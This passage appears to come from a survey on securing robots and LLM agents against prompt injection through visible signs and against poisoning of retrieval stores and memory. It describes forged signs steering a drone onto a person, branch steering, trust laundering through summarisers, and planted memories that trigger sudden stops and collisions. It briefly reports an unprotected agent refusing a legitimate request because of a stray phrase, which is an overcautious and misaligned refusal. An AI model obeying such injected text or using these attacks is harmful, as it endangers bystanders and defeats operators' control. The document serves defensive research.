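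A filter that recognized hostile wording perfectly would still let through false facts and harmlessly worded notices that have no authority over the robot. Dorzhiev's filter does not inspect the scene description, and it would not flag the fabricated obstacles even if it did.

With masking, the detector only has to find writing, not judge its intent. Masking protects the robot as long as the detector finds everything the planner could read, including small, slanted or partly hidden text. Samarakoon and colleagues used an easy case, with clearly printed notes in a fixed position. Masking also prevents the robot from reading legitimate signs and labels.

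Burbano and colleagues also consider accepting instructions only from authenticated sources. They think this could work in a household, where the robot can know everyone entitled to give it orders, but not on a public street, where a vehicle should obey a road worker with a hand-held sign even if the worker is a stranger. They conclude that a robot has to decide whether an instruction suits its physical state, surroundings and mission. But if the planner that read the sign makes that decision, the sign can also influence the decision.

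## Separating the model that reads the scene from the model that plans

A planner cannot follow instructions on a sign if the sign's words never reach it. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), a blog post about software that reads a user's email and acts on it, proposed dividing the work between two models so that the one giving orders never receives text from strangers. Most later research also concerns office software, but the idea carries over to robots fairly directly, because a sign reaches a robot's planner in much the same way as a hostile email reaches an assistant.

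### How the dual-model pattern works

The privileged planner is a language model that writes a plan using only the operator's request and a list of available commands. A separate model, the reader, handles all untrusted input, such as camera images and documents. The reader has no tools, so it cannot move the robot, search the web or write to memory. An interpreter, an ordinary program with no language model, carries out the plan line by line.

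When the plan needs a fact about the scene, the interpreter sends the reader an image and a question, then stores the answer in a named variable. Later lines of the plan can use that variable, so the planner can write "fly to the pad in variable 3" without receiving its value.

The answer must also fit a format fixed in advance, such as yes or no, a choice from a list, or a number within a range. The program that runs the reader can enforce this with constrained decoding, which removes every token that would break the format before the model picks one. If $V$ is the set of tokens that could still lead to a valid answer, the reader chooses token $t$ with probability

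$$P'(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(t \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)}{\sum_{u \in V} P(u \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)} & \text{if } t \in V \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the only valid answers are "yes" and "no", a sign carrying a hundred words of instructions can still only produce "yes" or "no".

Unlike a filter, the dual-model pattern does not have to recognise hostile text. The plan depends only on the operator's request, so it stays the same whatever text appears on signs, including text nobody has anticipated. This assumes that the request is genuine, that the interpreter has no bugs, and that no free text from the reader gets back to the planner. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, note that Willison's original version lets the planner see some restricted answers, such as a category from a fixed list. These answers let the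 planner adapt a little, but they also give outsiders a little influence over the plan.

### A drone choosing a landing pad

Suppose an operator tells a delivery drone to land on the first empty pad at a depot. The mission file lists three pads with their coordinates. Before take-off, the planner writes something like this:

```
for pad in [A, B, C]:
    occupied = reader("Is anything on this pad?", camera(pad))
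    if occupied == "no":
        land(pad)
        stop
return_home()
```

Suppose someone has put up a sign beside pad A telling drones to fly to a nearby car park. If a single model both read the scene and planned the flight, it might follow the sign instead of its plan. In this design, the plan contains no command to fly to a car park, and the answer from the model that reads the scene cannot add one. Whatever that model answers about the three pads, the drone will land on A, B or C, or go home. The designer can list all four outcomes before the flight and check each against the mission.

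But the sign could instead say that pad A is clear when a person is standing on it. If the reader accepts this, the variable changes from "yes" to "no", and the drone follows its plan exactly and lands on the person. CHAI's landing signs misled GPT-4o in a similar way in 71% of new images, and GPT-4o would be no better at judging them as the reader.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) distinguish control-flow integrity from data-flow security in a study of agents that operate a computer. Control-flow integrity, which the dual-model pattern provides, means that the planner alone fixes which commands can run, in what order and under what conditions. The pattern does not provide data-flow security, which would prevent untrusted material from corrupting the values used in those commands and conditions. In an attack they call "branch steering", a false value pushes the system down a branch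 that it already contains.

Restricting the answer to one bit limits what an attacker can express, but not necessarily how much harm a wrong answer can do. A wrong yes or no might lead an email assistant to file a message in the wrong folder, while the same error could lead the drone to treat a landing pad as empty when a person is on it.

The wording of the plan affects how much influence an attacker can have. If the plan had the reader list the pads it can see, a painted marking could have added a fourth pad in a place the operator never approved. Having the reader choose the best pad would leave the whole decision to it. The plan above only has the reader check whether each approved pad is physically occupied, one at a time, which is probably about as little as a useful plan can require.

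### Requiring a detector that cannot read to agree

The designer can make the "empty" answer harder to forge by requiring a second source. A conventional object detector, trained only to outline people, vehicles and objects, has no notion of what a sentence means. The plan would then land only if the reader answers "no" and the detector finds nothing on the pad. If a pad is occupied, the drone lands on it with probability

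$$P(\text{both wrong}) = P(\text{reader wrong}) \times P(\text{detector wrong} \mid \text{reader wrong}).$$

Suppose a sign fools the scene-reading model 71% of the time and the detector misses 5% of occupied pads (a made-up figure). If the two errors are independent, the drone lands on an occupied pad in about 3.6% of attacks. But both usually use the same camera, so glare or poor light could make them fail together, and the detector's miss rate when the sign fools the model could be much higher than 5%. An attacker might also disturb the image to make the detector fail, although that is a different task from writing a persuasive sign.

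Under the agreement rule, either source can also rule out a pad by itself. An attacker who makes pads A and B look occupied can still send the drone to C, where an accomplice is waiting for the parcel, or send it home. The detector makes the landing physically safer, but the attacker can still choose among the empty pads. To prevent this, the plan would need a rule for disagreements, such as asking the operator when the reader reports an object and the detector finds none.

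A second vision-language model is a weaker check than a detector that cannot read. Foerster and colleagues tested two cross-checks against branch steering on web pages where the attacker controlled only the advertisements. The first compared the reader's answer with the page's underlying code. It stopped a fake cookie notice in a simple static banner but missed it in a more elaborate type of banner. The second asked an independent vision-language model whether the answer fitted both the screenshot and the instruction. This model was set to favour security, which caused many false alarms, but it still accepted an answer that an altered advertisement image had produced.

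A sign beside a landing pad cannot affect a laser's height measurement, whereas an attacker on a web page can write both the picture and some of the code behind it. This is one reason to prefer a check based on a different physical signal. Foerster and colleagues did not test such a check, so the case for the non-language detector rests on reasoning about what a sign can affect.

### What CaMeL and FIDES add

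In the landing example, the reader only answers a yes-or-no question, but many tasks need it to supply a value that goes directly into a command. For example, a drone might read a bay number from a delivery label, then fly to that bay. Whoever printed the label then determines where the drone goes, even though the planner chose the right command.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that adds a record of origin to every value. The planner writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and the interpreter tags each value with its sources and who may read it. Just before each tool call, a policy function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. A drone's policy could refuse any `fly_to` whose coordinates did not come from the mission file. The false bay number would still be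 in its variable, but the drone would not fly to that bay.

FIDES, a Microsoft system, uses labels with simple arithmetic. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, mark each value as trusted ($\mathbf{T}$) or untrusted ($\mathbf{U}$), with a separate label for secrecy. When a value $z$ comes from $x$ and $y$, its label is the less trusted of the two, which they write as a join:

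$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y, \qquad \mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}.$$

A consequential command $f$ with arguments $a_1, \dots, a_n$ may run only if

$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_{a_1} \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_{a_n} = \mathbf{T}.$$

The label $\ell_f$ applies to the decision to issue the command and depends on everything the planner had read by then. Once the planner has read a single untrusted sentence, all its later decisions count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and leaves trusted results visible to the planner, since hiding those would make planning harder for no benefit.

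CaMeL's planner writes its program once. The program can contain branches, but the planner doesn't revise it when results arrive. FIDES calls the planner again after every step and lets it open a variable if it needs the contents, but the planner then loses access to consequential commands.

Under the strict rule, a drone could never use its camera images to decide whether to land, because every image of a public place is untrusted. FIDES allows an exception by recording a value's type as well as its trust. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no, which limits the influence of the untrusted material to one bit, while still rejecting an untrusted string. Costa and colleagues developed this with office assistants in mind. If a drone designer uses the exception for `land`, a forged sign could change that one bit, so designers need to judge what a wrong answer could trigger before allowing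 each exception.

Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the benchmark when it had suitable policies, but without policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every planner that Costa and colleagues tried, including FIDES. Hiding text from the planner therefore blocked only some of the attacks, and the rules on commands were needed to block the rest.

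The loss of usefulness depends on the comparison. FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o and obeyed the same policies, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Kolluri and colleagues report that task completion is up to 30% lower in systems of this type than in agents without such restrictions. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the share of tasks it completes in the banking part of AgentDojo.

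Kolluri and colleagues recover some of this by telling the planner what the policies are, so it can avoid steps that will be refused, and by letting a person endorse a piece of data. In their example, a harmless email contains ten tasks, and a user can approve ten actions or endorse the email once. A drone operator could similarly look at one photograph of the depot and confirm which pads are open. The endorsement is reliable only if the operator checks the photograph carefully, and it goes out of date as soon as someone walks onto a pad.

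### Where labels lose track of a branch

Garby and colleagues also found a gap in CaMeL's tracking. They demonstrated it with secrets, in a program that emails an attacker if a bank balance is high, but the same gap would affect trust labels. Here is another way to write the landing plan:

```
target = A
if reader("Is anything on pad A?") == "yes":
    target = B
land(target)
```

CaMeL marks a variable as depending on an untrusted condition only when it runs a line that changes the variable. If a forged sign makes the reader answer "no", the interpreter skips the third line, so `target` keeps the trusted label it got from the mission file. A policy that requires a trusted destination would then approve the landing, even though the forged sign determined where the drone lands.

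This is an old problem in computer security, and Garby and colleagues solve it with a small programming language that carries labels through every step, including branches. They proved its main properties in the proof checker Lean. An agent written in this language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL does with its policy checks turned off, and attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs where they were tried. No comparable proof exists for a robot's software, where many values pass through drivers and message systems that carry no labels.

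Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, models the whole arrangement mathematically, again with computer-checked proofs. He compares an agent with a hypothetical version that runs the same plan but never obeys untrusted text, and counts the agent as secure if it leaks nothing that version wouldn't. In his model of the dual-model pattern, an injection can only corrupt the reader's answer, not add a command. That answer may depend on anything in the question, including secrets, so it makes sense to send the reader a cropped image of the pad and leave out the customer's address.

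However, Dongol's theorems cover only leaks of information. He explicitly leaves out cases where an injection makes the agent do something harmful without revealing anything. A drone landing on a person is such a case, so a proof that an agent is secure against leaks does not show that its movements are safe.

A program can also inspect a fixed plan before anything moves. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, maps every sequence of steps the plan allows, then uses a program called a model checker to search the whole map for rule violations. One rule, for agents that assist security analysts, says that if the reader supplied the name of a computer, the agent must run a confirmation step before cutting that computer off from the network. An equivalent rule for the drone would require a detector check on every route to `land`. If a route skips the check, the model checker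 returns that route so the planner can repair the plan. The search only approximates loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It can establish that the drone will consult the detector, but not that the detector will be right.

### The cost of planning without looking

A literature search found no test of the dual-model pattern on a real or simulated robot. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) applies this and related patterns to ten cases, from operating-system assistants to software-engineering agents. The pattern's drawbacks for robots therefore have to be estimated from other machines.

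The computer-use study by Foerster and colleagues is the closest to robotics in one important respect, because an agent operating a graphical program normally looks at the screen after every action, much as a robot looks at the room. Under the dual-model pattern, the planner has to write the whole plan without seeing the screen, so it must anticipate every cookie notice, missing button and failed click, and write a branch for each.

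Foerster and colleagues instructed the planner to write each step in a fixed order. The model that reads the screen first describes it, and the plan then checks a specific prediction about the screen before acting. This made the plans much longer than those for AgentDojo, where tools return structured data.

| Average per plan | AgentDojo tasks | Screen tasks, simple instructions | Screen tasks, with the fixed order |
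|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |

About half of each long plan consisted of fallbacks that went unused in a given run, but they were worth including. The longer plans succeeded on 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts, compared with 11 for the shorter plans.

The paper's headline claim is that isolation retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance. This figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation. With isolation, the system solved 56.9% of them counting the best of five attempts, and 28.4% in a single attempt.

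A claimed improvement of 19% for UI-TARS, a small open model, also depends on counting several attempts. UI-TARS scored 24.4% on the full benchmark without isolation, apparently in one attempt, and 29.0% with isolation in three. Its first attempt with isolation scored 22.0%, slightly worse than without isolation. The single-attempt figures are the ones that matter for robots, because a drone cannot repeat a landing and keep the best result.

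Running the plan this way used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planner the full history again at every step. It solved a third of the 60 tasks in one attempt, compared with 42% for the CaMeL version. Given five attempts, both solved about two thirds.

The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of reader. Across three very different screen-reading models, success within five attempts on the same 60 tasks ranged only from 65% to 68%. Of nine planners tested on 17 tasks, GPT-5 did best, completing 12, and weaker planners tended to leave out the fallbacks. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so planning without seeing the screen probably hurts performance less now, but how much less is unknown.

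Separating the two models is harder for robots partly because their surroundings can change while they act, whereas a web page usually stays the same between clicks. A person can walk onto pad A after the reader has answered but before the drone lands, so a safe plan would have to repeat the question during the descent and include a branch for aborting the landing at any height. Each repetition is also another chance for a sign to mislead the reader.

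The closest robot experiment separated the model calls for different robots, rather than scene reading from planning. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) simulated two household robots working together in a kitchen under the control of GPT-4o-mini. Normally, the model receives both robots' observations in a single call and chooses an action for each. The researchers planted hostile text in only one robot's observations. When the robots shared a call, the other robot carried out at least one of the attacker's actions in three of five runs. When each robot had its own call, this happened in none of the five runs.

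Even with separate calls, the attacked robot still obeyed the attacker's text. On average, the team completed 90% of the attacker's goals with the shared call and 50% with separate calls. When the researchers planted the text in both robots' observations, separate calls no longer protected the second robot, which acted on the text in every run. This is expected, since each robot's model still chose actions from observations that contained the attack. The robots also shared a memory. A reworded attack entered it in all five runs and affected the other robot's actions in one. Five runs per condition are too few to estimate rates reliably, but the experiment shows that separating prompts has a limited effect if the attacker's text can still spread through shared memory.

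### When the robot ought to obey the sign

The landing plan has a practical defect even if nobody attacks it. A robot that works among people has to obey some of the text it sees, but the plan doesn't check for notices. If the depot closes pad A for repairs and puts up a notice, the drone will check whether anything is on the pad, find nothing, and land on wet concrete.

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call this difficulty "trust boundary confusion". It arises when the operator's instruction conflicts with one visible in the scene and the robot has no reliable way to tell which it should follow. The paper classifies signs by their effect rather than their wording, so a sign to turn right is helpful in front of a roadblock but misleading at the edge of a cliff. A sign is helpful if following it leads to a plan that respects the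 safety constraints, even if that overrides the operator. It is misleading if following it makes the robot do something unsafe or abandon the operator's purpose without good reason.

The defence makes three calls to the same underlying model. An observation agent transcribes any text or symbols in the image. A judgement agent receives the transcription, the operator's instruction and some safety norms for the setting, and returns one word, "helpful" or "misleading". If the word is "helpful", the system removes the operator's instruction and a planning agent writes the plan from the sign. If it is "misleading", the system tells the planning agent to ignore the sign and follow the operator.

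This resembles the dual-model pattern but gives a much weaker guarantee, because the judgement agent reads the hostile text and its verdict can give whoever wrote the sign control of the whole task. Chang and colleagues argue that attacks are harder because an attacker must deceive both the observation agent and the judgement agent. That seems wrong for a sign, since the attacker wants the observation agent to transcribe the words correctly and needs to deceive only the judgement agent.

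The paper gives results for each model with plain text added to the image. It counts a success when the plan is closer to the sign's instruction than to the operator's. A good defence should therefore have a low success rate for misleading text and a high one for helpful text.

| Model | Misleading, no defence | Misleading, with defence | Helpful, no defence | Helpful, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
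| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

These figures almost certainly come from image editing, not robotics. The paper does not label them, but it used 250 image-editing cases and 100 household robot cases, and the judgement agent's accuracy in the same results is always a multiple of 0.4%, as expected with 250 cases but not with 100. The helpful text was therefore a copyright notice or a request not to edit the picture, and the misleading text asked for a different edit.

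The misleading text rarely worked even without the defence. The defence mostly made models pay attention to text they had been ignoring. With it, GPT-5 went from following almost no helpful notices to following 97% of them. DeepSeek improved much less and still ignored 62% of the helpful notices, and a robot that did the same would ignore most "road closed" signs.

Tests with image editing also exposed GPT-4o to more elaborate misleading text. The most effective type succeeded in 28.7% of cases without the defence and 0.7% with it. The agent followed 86% of helpful notices written in the same style. None of the attacks was designed to get around the defence, for instance by making a sign look like a legitimate safety notice to the judgement agent. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that signs claiming high authority may look legitimate to that agent.

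With the observation agent alone, misleading text became more effective on six of the seven models. Its success rate rose from 5.5% to 36.0% on Gemini and from 11.5% to 29.1% on Claude. Chang and colleagues write that this arrangement moderately suppresses misleading behaviour, but that is true only of GPT-4o. A sign apparently has more influence when the planner receives it as clean text. Separating reading from planning could therefore make a robot less secure if free text still reaches the planner.

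Across the household robot tasks and image editing combined, misleading text succeeded in 2.46% of cases with the defence, and most models followed more than 95% of helpful text. The paper's prose gives no separate average for the robot tasks, which used still images and written plans. Without the defence, these tasks were more vulnerable to misleading text than image editing was, so the combined average may hide a weaker result for robots. Newer models have superseded all seven models tested, and they may be better at both reading signs and judging them.

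### A guarantee against noise and a test on one arm

Chang and colleagues also claim certified robustness through randomised smoothing. This technique makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. If one answer wins by a wide margin, a small disturbance cannot change the result. In the standard version with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, where the winning answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no disturbance with total size below

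$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and size means the square root of the summed squared pixel changes.

The main paper states the guarantee, but the derivation is in a supplement. It gives no value for $R$ and says the defence needs three model calls instead of one. Smoothing normally needs many calls for each image, so the measured system probably did not use it. In tests on the Qwen image-editing agent, attacks using invisible noise and full access to the model succeeded in 85% to 94% of cases without the defence and 34% to 56% with it.

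Ordinary JPEG compression reduced those rates to between 3% and 8%. Chang and colleagues object that compression also removes helpful signals, but the helpful signals in this test were invisible noise. Real safety notices don't take that form, so removing that noise does no harm.

Even a proven radius would not cover the attack that matters most in this section, a printed sign with false text. Such a sign replaces a whole region of the image with black letters on a white board, a change usually far outside any radius that smoothing can certify. The guarantee would help only against faint disturbances of the camera image.

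The physical test used one small robot arm and two scenes. In one, a handwritten note warned that the paint on a toy rabbit was still wet. The unprotected GPT-4o agent picked up the toy anyway, while the protected one raised an alert. In the other, a picture near the objects happened to contain a phrase about stopping. The unprotected agent refused a legitimate request, while the protected one carried it out. The driving and drone-landing demonstrations used edited or simulated scenes. The paper reports no repeated trials or success rates for any of these cases, so they show that the system can work but are not enough to support the paper's conclusion that the defence reliably transfers to physical deployments.

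Restricted values are a more cautious way to let a robot obey signs. The drone's reader could return one item from a short list, such as "no notice", "closed" or "use another pad", and the plan could allow a notice to rule out a pad but never to approve one. A forged "closed" notice would still waste a flight and could steer the drone to a different pad. A genuine notice that doesn't fit the list would have no effect. But no sign could cancel the operator's instruction or overrule the detector, as one still could with the judgement agent. A similar rule for a car on a public road would be much harder to write, because a legitimate detour may require a turn that nobody had listed in advance.

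### Networks that map images directly to motion

All of these designs need a place where a program can stop information before it reaches another program. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) describes vision-language-action models as combining perception, reasoning and control in one architecture. Such a model has no such place inside it. The words on a sign and the operator's instruction enter the same network and affect the same internal numbers. No named variable holds the answer to "is the pad occupied?", so a program cannot restrict that answer to yes or no, label it or compare it with a detector's answer.

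A dual-model planner in front of such a network protects only the instruction the network receives, because the network still processes the signs in its camera images. Masking the text in those images would help in tasks that require no reading.

Some researchers try to detect danger from the network's internal state instead. Liu and colleagues describe methods that steer hidden states towards safer behaviour, predict failures from internal features, or ask a person for help when the network is uncertain about its next token. These methods need access to the model's internals, which a company selling the model as a service may not provide. It is also unclear whether an unusual internal state reliably indicates a dangerous movement.

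The survey recommends designing future networks to expose information a monitor can use, such as their uncertainty, an estimated safety cost or a reason for the chosen action. That would make faults easier to find. But the network bases its reason on the same image as its action, so a sign in that image that changes the movement could also change the reason. A monitor therefore also needs some evidence that did not pass through the network.

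## Checking retrieved documents, maps and stored memories

A false entry in the retrieval store can reach the planner on every mission that involves its subject, whereas a misleading sign can affect a robot only while it is in the camera's view. In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) count maps, retrieved documents, memories and execution logs as part of a robot's knowledge of the world. One of their security goals is to keep all such material traceable to its source.

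### How a store picks what the planner reads

A store may hold thousands of entries, and the planner reads only a few at a time. Most systems choose them by similarity. An encoder, usually a small neural network, turns each entry $d$ into a list of numbers, $E(d)$, so that texts on the same subject get lists that point in similar directions. It does the same with the query $q$, which might be the operator's request or the current scene description. The system then scores every entry, often with the cosine of the angle between the two,

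$$s(q,d) = \frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert},$$

and gives the planner the $k$ entries with the highest scores.

An entry's score under this formula does not depend on who wrote it, when they wrote it or whether it is true. Suppose the delivery robot looks up the way to room 214. The building manager's note describes the east corridor and scores 0.83. A forged note describes a route through the loading bay and scores 0.86 because its wording is closer to the query. If $k$ is 1, the planner receives only the forged note.

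A robot's program can fetch a map entry by its room number instead of using similarity search. An attacker then has to alter the room's existing entry and gains nothing by adding another. Similarity search is harder to avoid for written rules and past experiences, where nobody knows in advance which entry will matter.

### Five texts among 2.7 million

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured how few false texts an attacker needs to add to a system's document store. Their question-answering system drew on 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia, and they added five false texts for each of 100 factual questions. An attack counted as successful if the system's reply contained the attacker's chosen false answer. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, 97% of the attacks succeeded, although the attacker could neither read the store nor query the model. On two larger stores, the rates were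 99% and 91%.

The attacker planted five texts among 2.7 million, but the model received only the top five, and about 96% of those were the attacker's. In a control test, planted texts that contained no answer still took all five places every time, though they changed only 3% of the replies, so a text can evidently rank high without being true or useful.

The attacker had to know the question in advance. That is easier with a delivery robot, which probably looks up the same few things every day.

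### AgentPoison's driving experiment

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked Agent-Driver, a language-model planner for cars that looks up similar driving situations in its memory and uses them as examples. The memory held about 23,000 experiences, and the researchers added 20 more (less than 0.1%). Each added experience paired a driving situation containing a trigger phrase with the decision to stop suddenly. They designed the trigger so that queries containing it would retrieve the planted experiences and ordinary queries would not.

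They ran the attack with two planner models and two types of encoder, one trained separately from the language model (contrastive) and one trained together with it (end-to-end).

| Planner and encoder | Every retrieved experience was planted | Sudden stop, when that happened | Collision | Correct actions without the trigger (before the attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, contrastive | 80.0% | 68.5% | 56.8% | 91.1% (91.6%) |
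| GPT-3.5, end-to-end | 84.4% | 64.9% | 59.6% | 92.0% (92.7%) |
| LLaMA-3 8B, contrastive | 78.0% | 94.7% | 54.7% | 84.0% (83.6%) |
| LLaMA-3 8B, end-to-end | 82.4% | 93.2% | 58.9% | 82.4% (83.0%) |

The last column explains why an operator would struggle to notice the attack. Without the trigger, the planner performed almost exactly as before.

The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval column. The collision rate is lower, between 55% and 60%, and may still overstate the attack's effect because the results include no collision rate for the unattacked planner. A weaker attack filled the whole selection with planted experiences in only 13% to 32% of trials, yet its collision rate was 37% to 43%. Either a partly planted selection can cause a crash, or some of these collisions had other causes.

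The attacker also needs a lot of access, both to write to the car's memory and to get the trigger into its queries. Chen and colleagues let the attacker inspect the encoder as well, though triggers designed for one encoder often worked on others. The test ran in software on the agent's published data. Two simple defences, rejecting unnatural text and rewording the query, left collision rates of 47% and 50%.

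### What has changed since 2024

Later work found that the success of these attacks depends heavily on what else is in the store. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran 13 attacks on ordinary question sets and on versions with extra correct texts. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of the ordinary Wikipedia questions, but on only 11% with the extra texts. The benchmark also included two attacks from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) that need only one planted text per question. The stronger one's success rate fell less, from 88% to 50%. Extra correct texts therefore help, but a robot typically has one current floor map and one set of site rules, so it may not have enough correct entries to crowd out a false one.

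Newer memory systems have a language model extract the important facts from a conversation and rewrite them instead of storing everything word for word. This rewriting seems to stop only attackers who haven't planned for it. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a personal, a medical and a financial assistant, each with 2,000 genuine memories and one planted one. The AgentPoison attack succeeded in 43% to 72% of trials on a store without rewriting. On systems that rewrite, it succeeded in at most 2% of trials with LangMem and Mem0, and in 6% to 31% with A-Mem. An attack designed to survive the rewriting succeeded in 77% to 95% of trials across all three. It still succeeded in 85% of trials when the agent's model was changed to GPT-5.4, and in 88% with Claude Opus 4.6.

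Attackers no longer need direct access to the memory store to plant text in it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes an attack in which a tool returns hostile text during one session. When the session ends, the memory system includes that text in its summary of the session, and a later session retrieves it.

Almost all of this evidence comes from text agents. Agent-Driver, the only vehicle system in these experiments, was tested without moving a car. The other robot evidence is limited to the simulated kitchen robots with shared memory and a memory test with a drone swarm. The success rates below are therefore a poor guide to how often a real robot would go wrong, though the mechanisms probably apply to robots too.

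### Deciding who may write

The earliest defence is to keep false entries out of the store, but researchers have neglected it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 135 studies, of which 42 focus mainly on attacking the store before retrieval and only 4 focus mainly on defending it at that stage.

For the delivery robot, write control could mean that only the building manager can change the map or the site rules, and that the planner and its tools can write only to a separate log. A compromised planner could then fill the log with nonsense but couldn't change the location of room 214 on the map. Write control also limits the damage when several people share an assistant. Wang and colleagues point out that one member's message can change what such a system later tells everyone else.

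Permissions identify the writer, though, and the writer is often a program passing on somebody else's text. In the *MemoryDojo* route, the robot's own memory software makes the entry with full permission. The store must therefore also record where the text came from.

### Capping trust by source

A provenance label on each entry makes that possible, but some rule has to turn the label into a decision. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested one that gives each incoming claim two scores between 0 and 1. One score reflects the channel it came through, such as a web page or a trusted user, and the other how confident the wording sounds. The claim's trust $r$ is the lower of the two:

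$$r = \min(r_{\text{source}},\ r_{\text{content}}).$$

Doubtful wording can lower the system's trust in a claim, but confident wording can't raise it above the limit for the claim's channel. The limit is necessary because attackers choose their own wording. When Singh phrased false claims authoritatively, the system's scorer gave them an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones.

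In the main test, a memory stored a value based on four trusted reports, and an attacker then sent false reports through a channel rated 0.2. Memories that accepted the latest report or assessed reports by their wording failed after one false report. A majority count withstood three and failed at ten. The capped memory withstood 50, with no failures in 400 trials.

The result has narrower limits than it seems to. Singh's memory keeps a probability for each candidate value. As the paper describes the update, a report of one value multiplies its odds against any rival by

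$$\frac{r\,(n-1)}{1-r},$$

where $n$ is the number of candidates. With two candidates and $r = 0.2$, the factor is 1/4, so every false report makes the false value less likely. The factor reaches 1 at $r = 0.5$, which fits Singh's finding that the defence holds up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55.

But the break-even point is $1/n$, and a robot often has more than two candidates. If a parcel could be in any of ten rooms, a report with trust 0.2 multiplies the odds for the room it names by 2.25, so 22 such false reports would outweigh four trusted reports rated 0.9. With two candidates, the problem is that true reports from a poor channel count against the truth. Ignoring every report below a fixed level of trust would avoid both problems.

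The cap also blocks true corrections. When Singh sent them through a channel rated 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% with the most conflicting noise. A delivery robot with this rule might disregard a visitor who correctly reports that a corridor is flooded.

An attacker can also get around the cap by passing a claim through a trusted tool. If a well-rated summariser reads the attacker's web page and the summary gets the summariser's rating, attack success returns to 100%. It drops back to zero if the summary keeps the web page's low rating instead. Singh simulated this tracking of ratings but didn't implement it. The test also supplied the channel ratings, and all the attacks were synthetic. The experiment therefore supports the rule's logic more than any particular success rate.

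### Filtering what the search returns

A filter examines entries after retrieval and before the planner reads them. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, noticed that PoisonedRAG's texts have an unusual concentration of words related to the question and the false answer. Their filter, FilterRAG, has a small language model answer the question from each retrieved text $d$, then calculates

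$$\text{density}(d) = \frac{\text{occurrences in } d \text{ of words related to the question or that answer}}{\text{number of different words in } d}$$

and discards the text if the result is 0.2 or more. A second version combines this figure with several others in a trained classifier.

With GPT-4 and a store of web documents, FilterRAG cut attack success from 82% to 9%, and the classifier cut it to 6%. The wrong answer appeared 5% of the time even with no attack, so both defenses removed most of the attack's effect. The paper concludes that performance drops by no more than 0.2%, but its own results contradict this. With LLaMA-3 on the same documents, accuracy was 66.7% on a clean store and 50.9% with FilterRAG.

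The test was also easy for the filter, because each search returned two planted texts and two genuine ones, and the system had to keep two. Against the original PoisonedRAG, where nearly everything retrieved was planted, a perfect filter would leave the planner with almost no text. Edemacu and colleagues tested no other attack. In the broader benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, methods that try to detect planted texts barely affected most attacks. Methods that combine detection with other changes did better, but none was robust.

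Filtering by word density seems particularly unsuited to maps. Almost every word in an entry such as "Room 214: second floor, east corridor" is related to the question, so FilterRAG would probably discard it.

### Answering separately and taking a vote

The next defence assumes that some retrieved texts will be false and limits their effect on the result. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. A false passage can corrupt only its own group's answer, even if it contains an instruction to ignore all other passages, because the model never reads the groups together.

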